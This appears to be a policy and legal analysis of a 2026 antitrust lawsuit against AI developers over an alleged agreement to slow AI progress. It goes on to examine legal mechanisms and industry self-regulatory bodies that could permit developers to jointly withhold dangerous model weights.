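Musk replied within about an hour, according to the plaintiffs. Hassabis connected the essay to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier.

### What the subscribers allege

The case is *Buist v. Anthropic*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They make a single claim, under section 1 of the Sherman Act, and ask for treble damages, a court order against the alleged agreement, and a jury trial.

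The plaintiffs claim that Amodei's essay was an offer and that Musk, Altman and Hassabis accepted it in their replies. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, quotes the plaintiffs' description of the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public," and notes that they have no internal documents, meeting minutes or confidential witnesses.

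According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), the plaintiffs cite a July statement in which executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They also allege private contacts through a working group of company representatives that had met regularly since that month.

The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they don't need to, because the Supreme Court refused in the engineers' case to let safety excuse a restraint on competition. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told Huamani that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety. His warning is in tension with the claim that subscribers are losing out because AI will improve too slowly, though both could be true.

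### Whether the executives made an agreement

Similar behavior by competitors isn't enough for a section 1 case, but the plaintiffs have more than that. One executive proposed coordination to his competitors, naming the industry and the purpose. Others endorsed it within hours, and three of the companies had already been talking. Altman's remark of September 14 is probably the most useful to the plaintiffs because it is about speed itself.

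An agreement is possible even though all this happened in public. In 2016 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit accusing four large US airlines of jointly limiting the number of seats they offered. The evidence included executives' public remarks in favor of "capacity discipline." Such a ruling lets the plaintiffs demand internal documents, but it doesn't establish that there was an agreement.

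The companies' best defense is to argue that their public statements don't show a definite agreement. Amodei named no speed limit, start date or penalty. Altman's only definite promise on September 12 was to bring in embedded evaluators. That doesn't require anyone to slow down, and Anthropic had said it would do it regardless. Musk's three words may mean only that he liked the essay. Competitors can also meet to discuss testing methods or security incidents without deciding how fast to improve their products.

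OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written days earlier that he expected voluntary slowdowns until the industry had common safety thresholds, according to *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues...* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). This is a weak source because Hetzscholdt credits its text to ChatGPT. If the account is right, it helps OpenAI show that it reached its view before Amodei's supposed offer, but the reference to common thresholds also suggests that OpenAI already expected a joint arrangement.

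SpaceXAI has the strongest defence on this point. The executives who signed the July statement came from the other three companies, and Lehane named only those three as working together. Without more evidence, the case against SpaceXAI rests largely on Musk's post.

Events since the filing could help either side. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The plaintiffs could argue that this delay and OpenAI's pause that month show two members carrying out the agreement. But OpenAI complained that pausing hurt it competitively, which would be odd if its main rivals had promised to slow down too. The plaintiffs could reply that such a sacrifice is a sign of an agreement. Internal records of why each company made its decision would matter much more than the timing.

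### Whether slower improvement limits output

The plaintiffs argue that agreeing to improve products more slowly restricts both output and quality. The European fines over diesel exhaust and the 1969 American suit over pollution controls lend this argument some support. The American case never reached a ruling, though, so it is a precedent for bringing such a claim but not for winning one.

The defendants can point out that they never agreed to serve fewer customers or answer fewer questions, and that every model already on sale stayed on sale. They can also dispute that a faster release is a better product. If a company spends three more months making an agent less likely to delete a customer's files, the customer waits longer but may get a more valuable product.

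That argument could succeed under the rule of reason because it concerns the quality of what customers buy. A claim that slowing down protects the public from a disaster would face the same difficulty as the engineers' argument about unsafe buildings. Under the per se rule, the court wouldn't consider either defense. If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, the choice of rule could therefore decide the case, and a judge might hesitate to apply the per se rule to such a vague and unfamiliar arrangement.

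### Whether anyone has lost money yet

Subscribers allege a "quality-adjusted overcharge," meaning that they pay the same price for a worse product than competition would have produced. The idea makes sense in principle, because companies sell these subscriptions partly on the promise of regular improvements.

Suppose a model would improve by 4% a month under full competition but by 3% under an agreement, and its value to someone paying $20 a month rises at the same rate. These figures are invented.

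| Time since the slowdown began | Shortfall in quality | Overcharge that month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | $0.19 |
| 12 months | 11% | $2.19 |

Over the year, the subscriber loses about $14, or $43 after trebling. With ten million subscribers, a small slowdown could eventually support a claim of about $435 million after trebling.

However, the subscribers sued six days after the essay, when the loss in this example would have been a few cents at most. The actual loss was probably zero, because models take months to develop. The plaintiffs concede that the agreement had not yet affected the products on sale, but argue that it had already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models.

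The claim for damages is weakest on injury, because damages require an injury that has already happened. The request for an order against the agreement is stronger, because a court can issue one based on threatened harm. Even later, the plaintiffs would have to estimate how good the models would have become without the agreement. That would be hard because model quality doesn't rise by a steady percentage, and a disappointing model may result from a failed training run rather than from the agreement.

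### What the request for a waiver shows

The plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they had a legal problem. As Stan describes the argument, asking for permission shows that the companies understood their plan as coordination, and going ahead without it shows intent. The plaintiffs point out that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency ordered the companies to slow down. In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse."

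By itself, the request looks more like caution than a sign of guilt. A company that meant to collude regardless of the law would have little reason to say publicly that it needed permission. Amodei also said that only some forms of coordination were legally difficult, which fits a plan to start with the lawful ones and wait for help with the rest. If judges treated such requests as signs of guilt, companies would stop making them.

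The defendants can also cite *Noerr* (1961), in which the Supreme Court held that companies don't violate the Sherman Act by jointly lobbying the government, even for a law that would hurt their competitors. The plaintiffs in *Buist* seem to accept this. According to Huamani, they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. A judge might still let a jury hear about the request as background to what the companies did next.

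Altman's next statement is more of a problem for OpenAI. He wrote that the company did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation." Read alone, this sounds like a decision to go ahead with coordination that Amodei thought might be illegal. But the full sentence is about beginning "the work of providing this confidence," and it followed praise for consistent federal safety requirements. He could have meant tests and outside evaluators, which OpenAI can arrange without agreeing with competitors on how fast to develop AI. The case against the companies would become much stronger if internal messages showed that lawyers had warned against a joint slowdown and the companies had then agreed to one.

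### Where the case stands

By October 3, the plaintiffs had served all four companies, and none had responded to the complaint. The court had not certified a class, so the four plaintiffs did not yet represent other subscribers. OpenAI's response was due on October 14 and the others' on October 15. The first case conference, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, is scheduled for December 23. As of early December, there is no publicly reported ruling or settlement.

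The companies will probably ask the judge to dismiss the case, if they haven't already. The judge would then assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decide whether they plausibly show an agreement and an injury. If the judge dismissed the case only because of its timing, subscribers with better evidence of harm could still sue later.

### If the exchange had been about weights

Suppose the chief executive of Alder, the invented developer from earlier examples, publishes an essay proposing a limit on open-weight models. No developer would release the weights of a model that, after fine-tuning, gives a novice more than a 10% chance of making a dangerous virus. The essay ends, "We will hold to this if others do." An hour later, the head of Birch posts, "Alder is right. We're in."

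These posts would be better evidence of an agreement than the ones in *Buist*. Alder proposed a definite limit and promised to keep to it if its competitors did, and Birch promised to follow the limit. If Birch's chief executive had written only "Alder is right," that post would be closer to Musk's reply.

Harm from a withheld release could also be easier to prove than harm from a slowdown, which makes every future model slightly worse by an unknown amount. If Birch had announced that it would publish a model on March 1 and cancelled the release after the exchange, customers could point to the model they didn't get and the hosting prices they expected to pay.

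The other facts could push the case in either direction.

| Issue | Stronger claim | Weaker claim |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | Birch had no limit before Alder's essay | Birch had published the same limit a year earlier |
| Private contact | The executives settled on 10% before posting | They had never discussed it |
| Later conduct | Birch withholds a model it had planned to release | Birch publishes a model above the line |
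| Effect on customers | Cheaper hosts were ready to offer the model | An outsider publishes an equally good one that week |
| Request for a waiver | They ask for one and start withholding before they get an answer | They ask for one and make no joint promise in the meantime |

Birch could reduce its legal risk by writing instead that it had chosen its limit for its own reasons and would keep it whatever Alder did. It could still praise Alder's essay and ask Congress to make the limit law. If Birch sold only hosted access and had never planned to publish weights, customers would struggle to show that its promise had harmed them.

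## Ways a government could permit joint restraint

Alder and Birch could also seek permission before promising each other anything. The US government could give it in several ways, from published guidance to a law that makes withholding compulsory. The weaker options mostly protect joint research and testing. To be reasonably safe in withholding weights together, developers would need an act of Congress or, possibly, an agreement that the president approves on national defense grounds. US permission would not protect them from European or Chinese competition law.

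| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it protects against | Could it cover withholding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | Nobody | Federal lawsuits, in practice | Unlikely |
| Business review letter | Nobody | A Justice Department lawsuit, in practice | In principle |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts | The per se rule and treble damages | No, but it covers joint testing |
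| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Courts, and companies that join | Federal and state antitrust claims | Possibly |
| Dedicated exemption | Courts | Whatever claims Congress chooses | Yes |
| Legal requirement | Every developer the law covers | Antitrust claims over obeying it | Yes |

### Guidelines from the antitrust agencies

The guidelines that the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew in December 2024 would have given a withholding agreement little protection. Under their general safety zone, the agencies presumed a collaboration lawful if its members together held no more than 20% of the market. The zone excluded agreements that are illegal per se, which a withholding agreement might be. A group that small also couldn't keep many dangerous models off the internet.

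On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public whether they should write new guidelines, and took comments until April 24. Several submissions discussed AI. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, asked for safe harbors for joint research, data centers, safety testing and privacy tools. He also wanted companies to be free to cooperate on preventing models from producing dangerous content, but he excluded "naked agreements" on output from the safe harbors.

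The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) asked for the 20% zone to be restored and for a 25% zone for joint research, like Europe's. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, also proposed restoring an old safe harbor for sharing information through a third party. That safe harbor covered only data more than three months old, so it would be useless for warning a rival about a dangerous model.

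A better precedent for warnings about dangerous models is the statement that US antitrust agencies issued in 2014 to reassure companies that wanted to share information about cyberattacks. The agencies reasoned that this information is usually technical and very different from plans about prices or output. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposed a similar statement for AI safety. This would suit a warning that a model can help someone make a virus, but it would suit an agreement to withhold weights much less well, because a promise not to publish a model is itself a plan about output.

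The antitrust agencies had issued no guidance on AI security when Just Security published *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, some time after late July. In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion. Ferguson had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, so he may still favor new ones, but probably not ones that allow an agreement to withhold model weights.

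### Asking the Justice Department first

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department replies in a business review letter that it doesn't currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. The department can change its mind after issuing a favorable letter, and the letter doesn't bind anyone else.

In 2020, for example, the department concluded that a platform for licensing 5G patents was unlikely to harm competition. As ICLE notes, one important safeguard was that patent owners could still license their patents individually. A withholding agreement lacks this safeguard because its purpose is to stop members from releasing weights individually.

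Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is too slow for urgent security work. Delay matters less for an agreement on weights, because developers could settle the terms before any of them had a model above the threshold. The bigger risk is that a review produces no useful answer. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* suggests that AI companies may have avoided asking for one because a refusal to answer would leave them more uncertain and more worried about an investigation.

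### The cooperative research act

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, when companies complained that antitrust law discouraged joint research, and extended it to joint production in 1993. Courts must judge the ventures it covers under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the agencies about a venture are also liable only for actual damages instead of treble damages. In the earlier example of customers who lost $84 million, the largest possible award would fall from $252 million to $84 million.

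Alder and Birch could use the act, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, to build a joint laboratory that tests how dangerous their models become after fine-tuning. The act wouldn't cover an agreement to withhold weights based on the results, because it excludes agreements that restrict how members market, distribute or provide their products. It also protects organisations that write technical standards, but not the companies that take part in them.

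Felstead proposes amending the act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review, and would start only after a specific trigger, such as the discovery of a dangerous ability. The amendment would exempt a withholding agreement from the per se rule. The agreement could still lose under the rule of reason, because the act requires courts to weigh factors "affecting competition," and preventing an attack may not be one, so Congress would also have to direct courts to consider safety.

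### Voluntary agreements for national defense

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements that help provide for the national defense, if the president approves. Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it, but section 708 has no expiry date. The government has used it to organise shipping for the military and, during the Covid-19 pandemic, medical supplies. In 2025 the Energy Department used it to set up a consortium of nuclear fuel companies.

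The procedure involves far more supervision than the other ways of permitting an agreement:

1. The president, or an official acting for the president, finds that conditions may threaten the national defense.
2. Companies draft the agreement at meetings that a government official chairs. The Justice Department and the FTC take part, and someone keeps a full transcript.
3. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose.
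4. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

A member that follows the approved agreement then has a defense against federal antitrust claims and similar state ones.

Nobody has tested whether section 708 could cover an agreement to withhold model weights. The best-known agreements under the section aimed to increase the supply of things like ships or masks, while this one would reduce supply. But the section doesn't require an agreement to increase supply, and withholding weights that could help people make biological weapons could plausibly serve the national defense. Section 708 would be the quickest way for a president to get such an agreement with real legal protection, because Congress wouldn't have to act.

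### What broadcasters did with their exemption

The US television industry used a short antitrust exemption, granted by the Television Program Improvement Act of 1990, to restrain itself. In 1982 a federal court had ruled that one of the advertising limits in the broadcasting association's code was illegal per se, and the association dropped the whole code. When Senator Paul Simon later pressed the television networks to reduce violence in their programs, they replied that a joint standard could be illegal.

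Simon's act gave networks, stations, cable companies and producers three years to discuss and agree on voluntary guidelines about violence. It didn't require anyone to take part, and it didn't protect any agreement that led to a boycott.

ABC, CBS and NBC did not publish joint standards until December 1992, two years into the exemption. The standards discouraged gratuitous violence and scenes that made violence look glamorous, and each network applied them to its own programs. In mid-1993, a few months before the exemption ended, the three networks and Fox agreed to show warnings before violent programs. Broadcasters and cable companies later paid outside researchers to monitor what they showed.

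It's hard to tell whether this reduced violence on television. A study funded by the cable industry found violence in about 60% of programs in the mid-1990s, but it had no comparable figure from before the standards. Congress wasn't satisfied, and in 1996 it required new televisions to include the V-chip, which lets parents block violent programs.

The exemption got competitors to agree on something they had avoided for years, but the talks took two years, which would be far too slow for AI developers. The act protected guidelines, which are weaker than a withholding agreement with penalties. Under similar wording, Alder and Birch could publish a shared threshold, but persuading hosting platforms to refuse models from a developer that ignored it might count as a boycott.

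### The exemption before Congress

The main AI proposal is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Senate on July 23, 2026, and representatives from both parties introduced it in the House the same day. The sponsors modelled it on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability.

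*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), an announcement from Senator Jim Banks's office, presents the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage. It doesn't mention the provision that matters most for model weights, which protects agreements to reduce certain AI risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release" of AI, or its development, training or use.

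Suppose Alder and Birch turn the 10% virus limit from the earlier example into a formal agreement. Under the bill, they would proceed roughly as follows:

1. They identify a risk that the bill covers. Substantial help with biological weapons is one. Others include cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI.
2. Before starting, they send the Justice Department a written notice that describes the risk and the restriction. They don't need the department's approval.
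3. If a customer sues, they must prove that they probably acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the risk. The bill allows other purposes to play only an insubstantial part.
4. Even if they prove this, the attorney general can still seek an injunction by showing that the agreement is reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall.

The third step could be hard for a company that sells hosted access, because the company gains when a free rival disappears. An email about the extra revenue could undermine its claim that safety was the only purpose. An open-source-first developer would find it easier to prove its motives, since withholding weights clearly costs it money. At the fourth step, a skeptical administration could argue, for instance, that defenders need open American models to find and fix software flaws.

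The bill's text prohibits price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts in the sharing of information and assistance, but does not apply that prohibition to agreements that limit releases, a distinction missing from the announcement by Banks's office. The requirement of an exclusive safety purpose should still rule out price-fixing. It is less clear whether it rules out a boycott of a developer that keeps publishing dangerous weights, because the organisers might honestly want to reduce risk.

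An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), gave the agencies more power. Representative Bob Latta proposed it in June for the annual defense bill. Companies would have had to notify both the FTC and the attorney general, and either office could have gone to court if it decided that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition. According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year.

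Other AI bills offer less antitrust protection. A House draft would renew the 2015 cybersecurity law, which Congress had extended only until the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That law helps companies share threat information but not withhold products. Press accounts of the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October focus on outside evaluators, powers to block a model and limits on state laws, and do not mention an antitrust exemption.

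### A law that requires withholding

Anthropic's draft bill is closer to the strongest option, a legal requirement to withhold. Such a requirement carries almost no antitrust risk and binds developers that would never sign an agreement, but its effect depends on when it applies. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the judgment of the department or outside evaluators (Hashim, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026).

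A requirement that the risk be imminent suits hosted models better than weights. Someone might download Alder's model today and misuse it two years from now. If the government knew of no particular plot, a judge might decide that the danger wasn't imminent and allow the release. By the time a plot came to light, thousands of people could have copies. A law on weights would work better with a capability threshold that applies before release, whether or not anyone is known to be planning an attack.

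The US government may already have some power to compel restraint. Just Security reports that the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days in 2026. A permanent ban on publishing certain weights would probably face a free-speech challenge, since US courts have held that the First Amendment protects some computer code. The courts haven't settled whether it also protects model weights.

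### Whether an exemption is worth having

Supporters of an exemption argue that antitrust law already seems to discourage cooperation among AI developers. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that members "have not had a conversation about how to counter" distillation because of antitrust concerns, according to Just Security. Supporters add that a statute can stop private lawsuits, which guidelines can't do.

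Just Security also gives a reason for developers to limit releases together. If several companies have comparable models, a foreign rival needs access to only one of them to train a copy. A company that restricts access on its own therefore gains little protection, and the same is true of a company that withholds weights on its own.

Government permission would help a withholding agreement most by making it easier to enforce. Developers could openly write deposits, shared tests and penalties into a contract without giving plaintiffs evidence to use against them, and they could ask a court to enforce it.

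Opponents have good reason to worry about collusion and capture, in which companies shape a rule to serve themselves. A company that sells hosted access could use safety as a pretext for eliminating competitors' free models. Ferguson's suspicion reflects this concern. In October, the Trump administration called the AI companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The companies had asked for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, so the criticism applies less to a narrow exemption for dangerous weights.

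Some companies may also be using antitrust law as an excuse when they are reluctant to cooperate for other reasons. Just Security, whose contributors worked on the July bill, acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. An exemption would remove the excuse, but developers would still have as much to gain from releasing their weights.

A mandate deals with that problem better, since it also covers developers that would rather not cooperate. Brookings similarly argues that voluntary safety codes are only as good as their weakest participant. But Congress has to agree on a threshold before it can pass a mandate, whereas willing developers could start under an exemption and choose their own threshold. The two can work together if the exemption is temporary and Congress uses what developers learn to write a law.

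### Conditions that would meet the objections

Past exemptions and current proposals contain several conditions that would make abuse harder. The July bill includes only some of them.

| Worry | Condition | In the July bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies hide a cartel behind safety | An official supervises meetings and approves the agreement | No, only advance notice |
| Meetings become a place to discuss business | No sharing of price or customer data | Partly: no exchange of price or cost information |
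| The public can't check the agreement | Publication of its terms | No, notices stay secret |
| The exemption outlives its purpose | A sunset date | No |
| Companies stretch the exemption | Narrow triggers, with the burden of proof on companies | Yes |
| The agreement does more harm than good | The government can ask a court to stop it | Yes |

Just Security seems too confident in calling abuse "highly unlikely" under the bill's safeguards. The Justice Department would learn about an agreement mainly from the companies' own notice, and the bill gives it no new power to demand their test results. Outsiders might not know an agreement existed until they noticed that models had stopped appearing.

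Publishing a full notice of the agreement could be dangerous, because it might describe how an unreleased model helps build a weapon. Developers could instead publish the members' names, the threshold, the tester and the end date, and give the technical details only to officials. Customers would then know enough to complain if the agreement went further than safety required.

Supervision would help most with the choice of threshold. An official who attended the meetings, as under section 708, could ask why members had chosen a 10% limit and whether it excluded a particular competitor's model. Congress could also assign this work to a supervised industry body, which might have some immunity of its own.

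A sunset date needs more care here than it did for television. If members know when the exemption ends, they have less future cooperation to lose as that date approaches, so they are more tempted to break the agreement. Congress could reduce this problem by deciding on renewal at least a year ahead, or by letting agreements already in force run for a fixed period after the exemption ends.

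## Industry bodies with power to enforce

Congress could assign a self-regulatory organization (SRO), an industry body that writes rules for its members and punishes those that break them, to supervise a withholding agreement. Firms are most likely to obey an SRO's rules when they have to join, inspectors check what they do, violations carry heavy penalties, and a government agency can step in if the SRO fails to act. Three American examples meet these conditions to very different degrees. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates stockbrokers, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants, and Responsible Care is the chemical industry's safety program.

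| | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a firm operate without joining? | No | In theory, but every US nuclear operator belongs | Yes |
| Who inspects? | FINRA's staff | INPO's staff and experts from other plants | Nobody; members assess themselves |
| Strongest penalty | Expulsion, which ends the business | A report to the federal regulator | Expulsion from the trade association |
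| Government agency behind it | Securities and Exchange Commission | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None with a formal role |

### FINRA and the right to trade

A brokerage firm has to belong to FINRA to trade securities in the United States. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). Until Congress ended the option in 1983, a broker could register directly with the SEC instead of joining FINRA's predecessor.

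FINRA examines its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC also has final authority over FINRA's rules. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes first need public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months.

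The SEC has had to use its authority over FINRA's predecessor, which was responsible for policing dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, even though those dealers had a lot of influence over it. In 1994 two economists reported that the dealers almost never quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The SEC censured FINRA's predecessor in 1996 and, as Thomas notes, made it reserve board seats for the public.

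### INPO and pressure among chief executives

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The utilities that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year because they feared that another accident at any one plant could close them all.

About every two years, a team from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that includes experts from other utilities inspects and grades each US nuclear plant. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it reveals them at a yearly meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also gives operators a financial interest in each other's safety, because if an accident costs more than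 one plant's insurance covers, the operators of all reactors share the excess, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor.

INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but it can show its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which does. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO had done this twice, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO can also put pressure on a company's directors. After the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty, INPO sent the utility's board a scathing letter about the company's management, and the two top executives soon left.

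Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO was not solely responsible for the decline. King and Lenox add that INPO had few members, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the NRC was what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet."

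### What happened without sanctions

The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the decade. The program's origin fits a pattern found by Jennifer Nash, in which trade associations impose environmental codes on their members in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

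Every association member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required members to reduce waste, for example, but let each company decide by how much. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the program but had never done so. King and Lenox attribute its limited control partly to antitrust law, which restricts the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another.

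Published in 2000, their study tested whether the program worked anyway. They used the emissions reports that factories must file with the US government, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones.
2. They estimated how much a plant of that size, making that kind of product, would normally release in that year.
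3. They scored each plant by how far it was above or below this estimate, and averaged the scores for each firm.
4. They compared the yearly improvement of members, which numbered 130 in 1990 and 160 in 1996, with that of other firms.

Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. After 1990, members also improved slightly more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year, on a scale where firms' yearly changes typically varied by about 0.4. It was statistically significant in the main analysis but not in a stricter one that controlled for fixed differences between firms, and King and Lenox call the finding "weakly supported." The stricter analysis relied only on the few firms that joined or left during those years, so it was unlikely to detect a small difference. The safer conclusion is that members did no better than non-members.

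A second comparison, using total emissions, gives the same result. After the program began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so the program may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to companies outside it. Members may also have reported their pollution more carefully, or had already made the easy cuts.

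King and Lenox suspected that a company with a poor record might join an industry body to look respectable, then do only what outsiders can see. A body for model weights would have the same problems. A developer could sign an agreement to withhold weights, then run tests too weak to reveal dangerous capabilities.

By 2002, the chemical industry had strengthened Responsible Care by replacing its codes with a new management system and adding a security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report partly credited the research with improving Responsible Care. He adds that effective programs usually combine an outside threat with impartial checks and a way to revise the rules.

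### When antitrust law gives way to a regulator

A trade body that can put a competitor out of business looks much like a boycott, so courts have had to decide how much antitrust law applies to it. The Supreme Court has inferred a limited antitrust exemption for stock exchanges, known as implied immunity, although securities law contains no general one.

*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) arose after the exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas securities firms and refused to tell the owner why. The Court said that an ordinary group of competitors would have broken antitrust law by doing this. Congress had given the exchange a duty to regulate its members, but that displaced antitrust law "only to the minimum extent necessary" for the system to work. The exchange lost because it had offered the owner no explanation or hearing, and the SEC had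 no power to review the decision.

*Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) went the other way. Investors had accused ten investment banks of jointly making buyers of newly listed shares pay inflated commissions and promise to buy more shares later at higher prices. The Court ended the lawsuit even though the SEC disapproved of some of this conduct. It considered four questions:

- Is the conduct central to what the regulator's law covers?
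- Does the regulator have authority over it?
- Does the regulator use that authority?
- Could the regulator and antitrust courts give companies conflicting instructions?

In *Billing* the answer to all four questions was yes. A private association of AI developers would fail on the second, however careful its procedures. A body whose threshold and rulings a federal agency actively reviewed would have a much better case for withholding weights, but it still couldn't use its powers to fix the price of hosted access. Congress could avoid the uncertainty by writing an express exemption. It could also accidentally remove the protection by including a clause that preserves antitrust law, because the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that such a clause rules out implied immunity.

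A state that set up its own body would face a similar test. North Carolina's dental board, on which practicing dentists held most of the seats, told businesses not run by dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused the board antitrust immunity because the state hadn't actively supervised it.

### The constitutional challenge to FINRA

The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give a private body. In 2023 FINRA moved to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage, through a fast-track procedure. Alpine argued that a private organization was exercising government power without enough supervision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA couldn't expel Alpine without first giving the SEC a chance to review the decision, because the firm would be out of business before a later review. The ruling was preliminary and left FINRA's other powers in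 place. In 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, has raised constitutional objections to copying FINRA for AI. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, tries to meet such objections by having a government agency approve every rule and hear appeals. He also sees a constitutional advantage in using a private non-profit, because the president couldn't remove its board but can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will.

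If an industry body enforces limits on releasing weights, the *Alpine* ruling suggests that a government agency should review its harshest penalties before they take effect. An order to delay a release should be easier to defend than an expulsion, since the developer stays in business and can publish the weights later if it wins its appeal.

### An enforcing body for model weights

Suppose that Congress makes it illegal to publish the weights of a frontier model without clearance from an industry body, and that Alder, the invented developer, wants to publish one. The process could work like this:

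1. Alder gives the body's testers a copy of the weights in a secure facility.
2. The testers strip the model's refusals and fine-tune it as an attacker would, then compare the result with the shared capability threshold.
3. A panel with no one from a rival developer rules on the release by a fixed deadline.
4. If the panel refuses, Alder can appeal to a supervising agency and then to a court. The weights stay private in the meantime, but Alder can keep selling hosted access.
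5. If the panel agrees, Alder publishes the exact file that the testers examined. A digital fingerprint of the file lets anyone check that it's the same one.

Membership would have to be compulsory for any developer that could build a model above the threshold. Thomas would start with developers that have trained a model using at least 10^26 operations. The agency, not its members, could change that figure and would eventually replace it with a test of capability. The figure is probably too high for an agreement on releasing weights, because distillation can make smaller models dangerous. A quick screening test for every sizeable open-weight release would catch more of the dangerous models.

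Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, so a team of 50 testers would cost about $50 million a year, not counting computing power. That is far more than the Frontier Model Forum's yearly revenue, but small compared with FINRA's budget. Thomas proposes funding the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, so that it wouldn't depend on any one developer.

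He would also give independent board members a majority of two or three seats, similar to FINRA's board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. He expects members to support enforcement because they want their rivals scrutinized. That motive is also a reason for caution when the decision is about releasing weights, so employees of companies that sell hosted access could help write the tests but shouldn't vote on a release.

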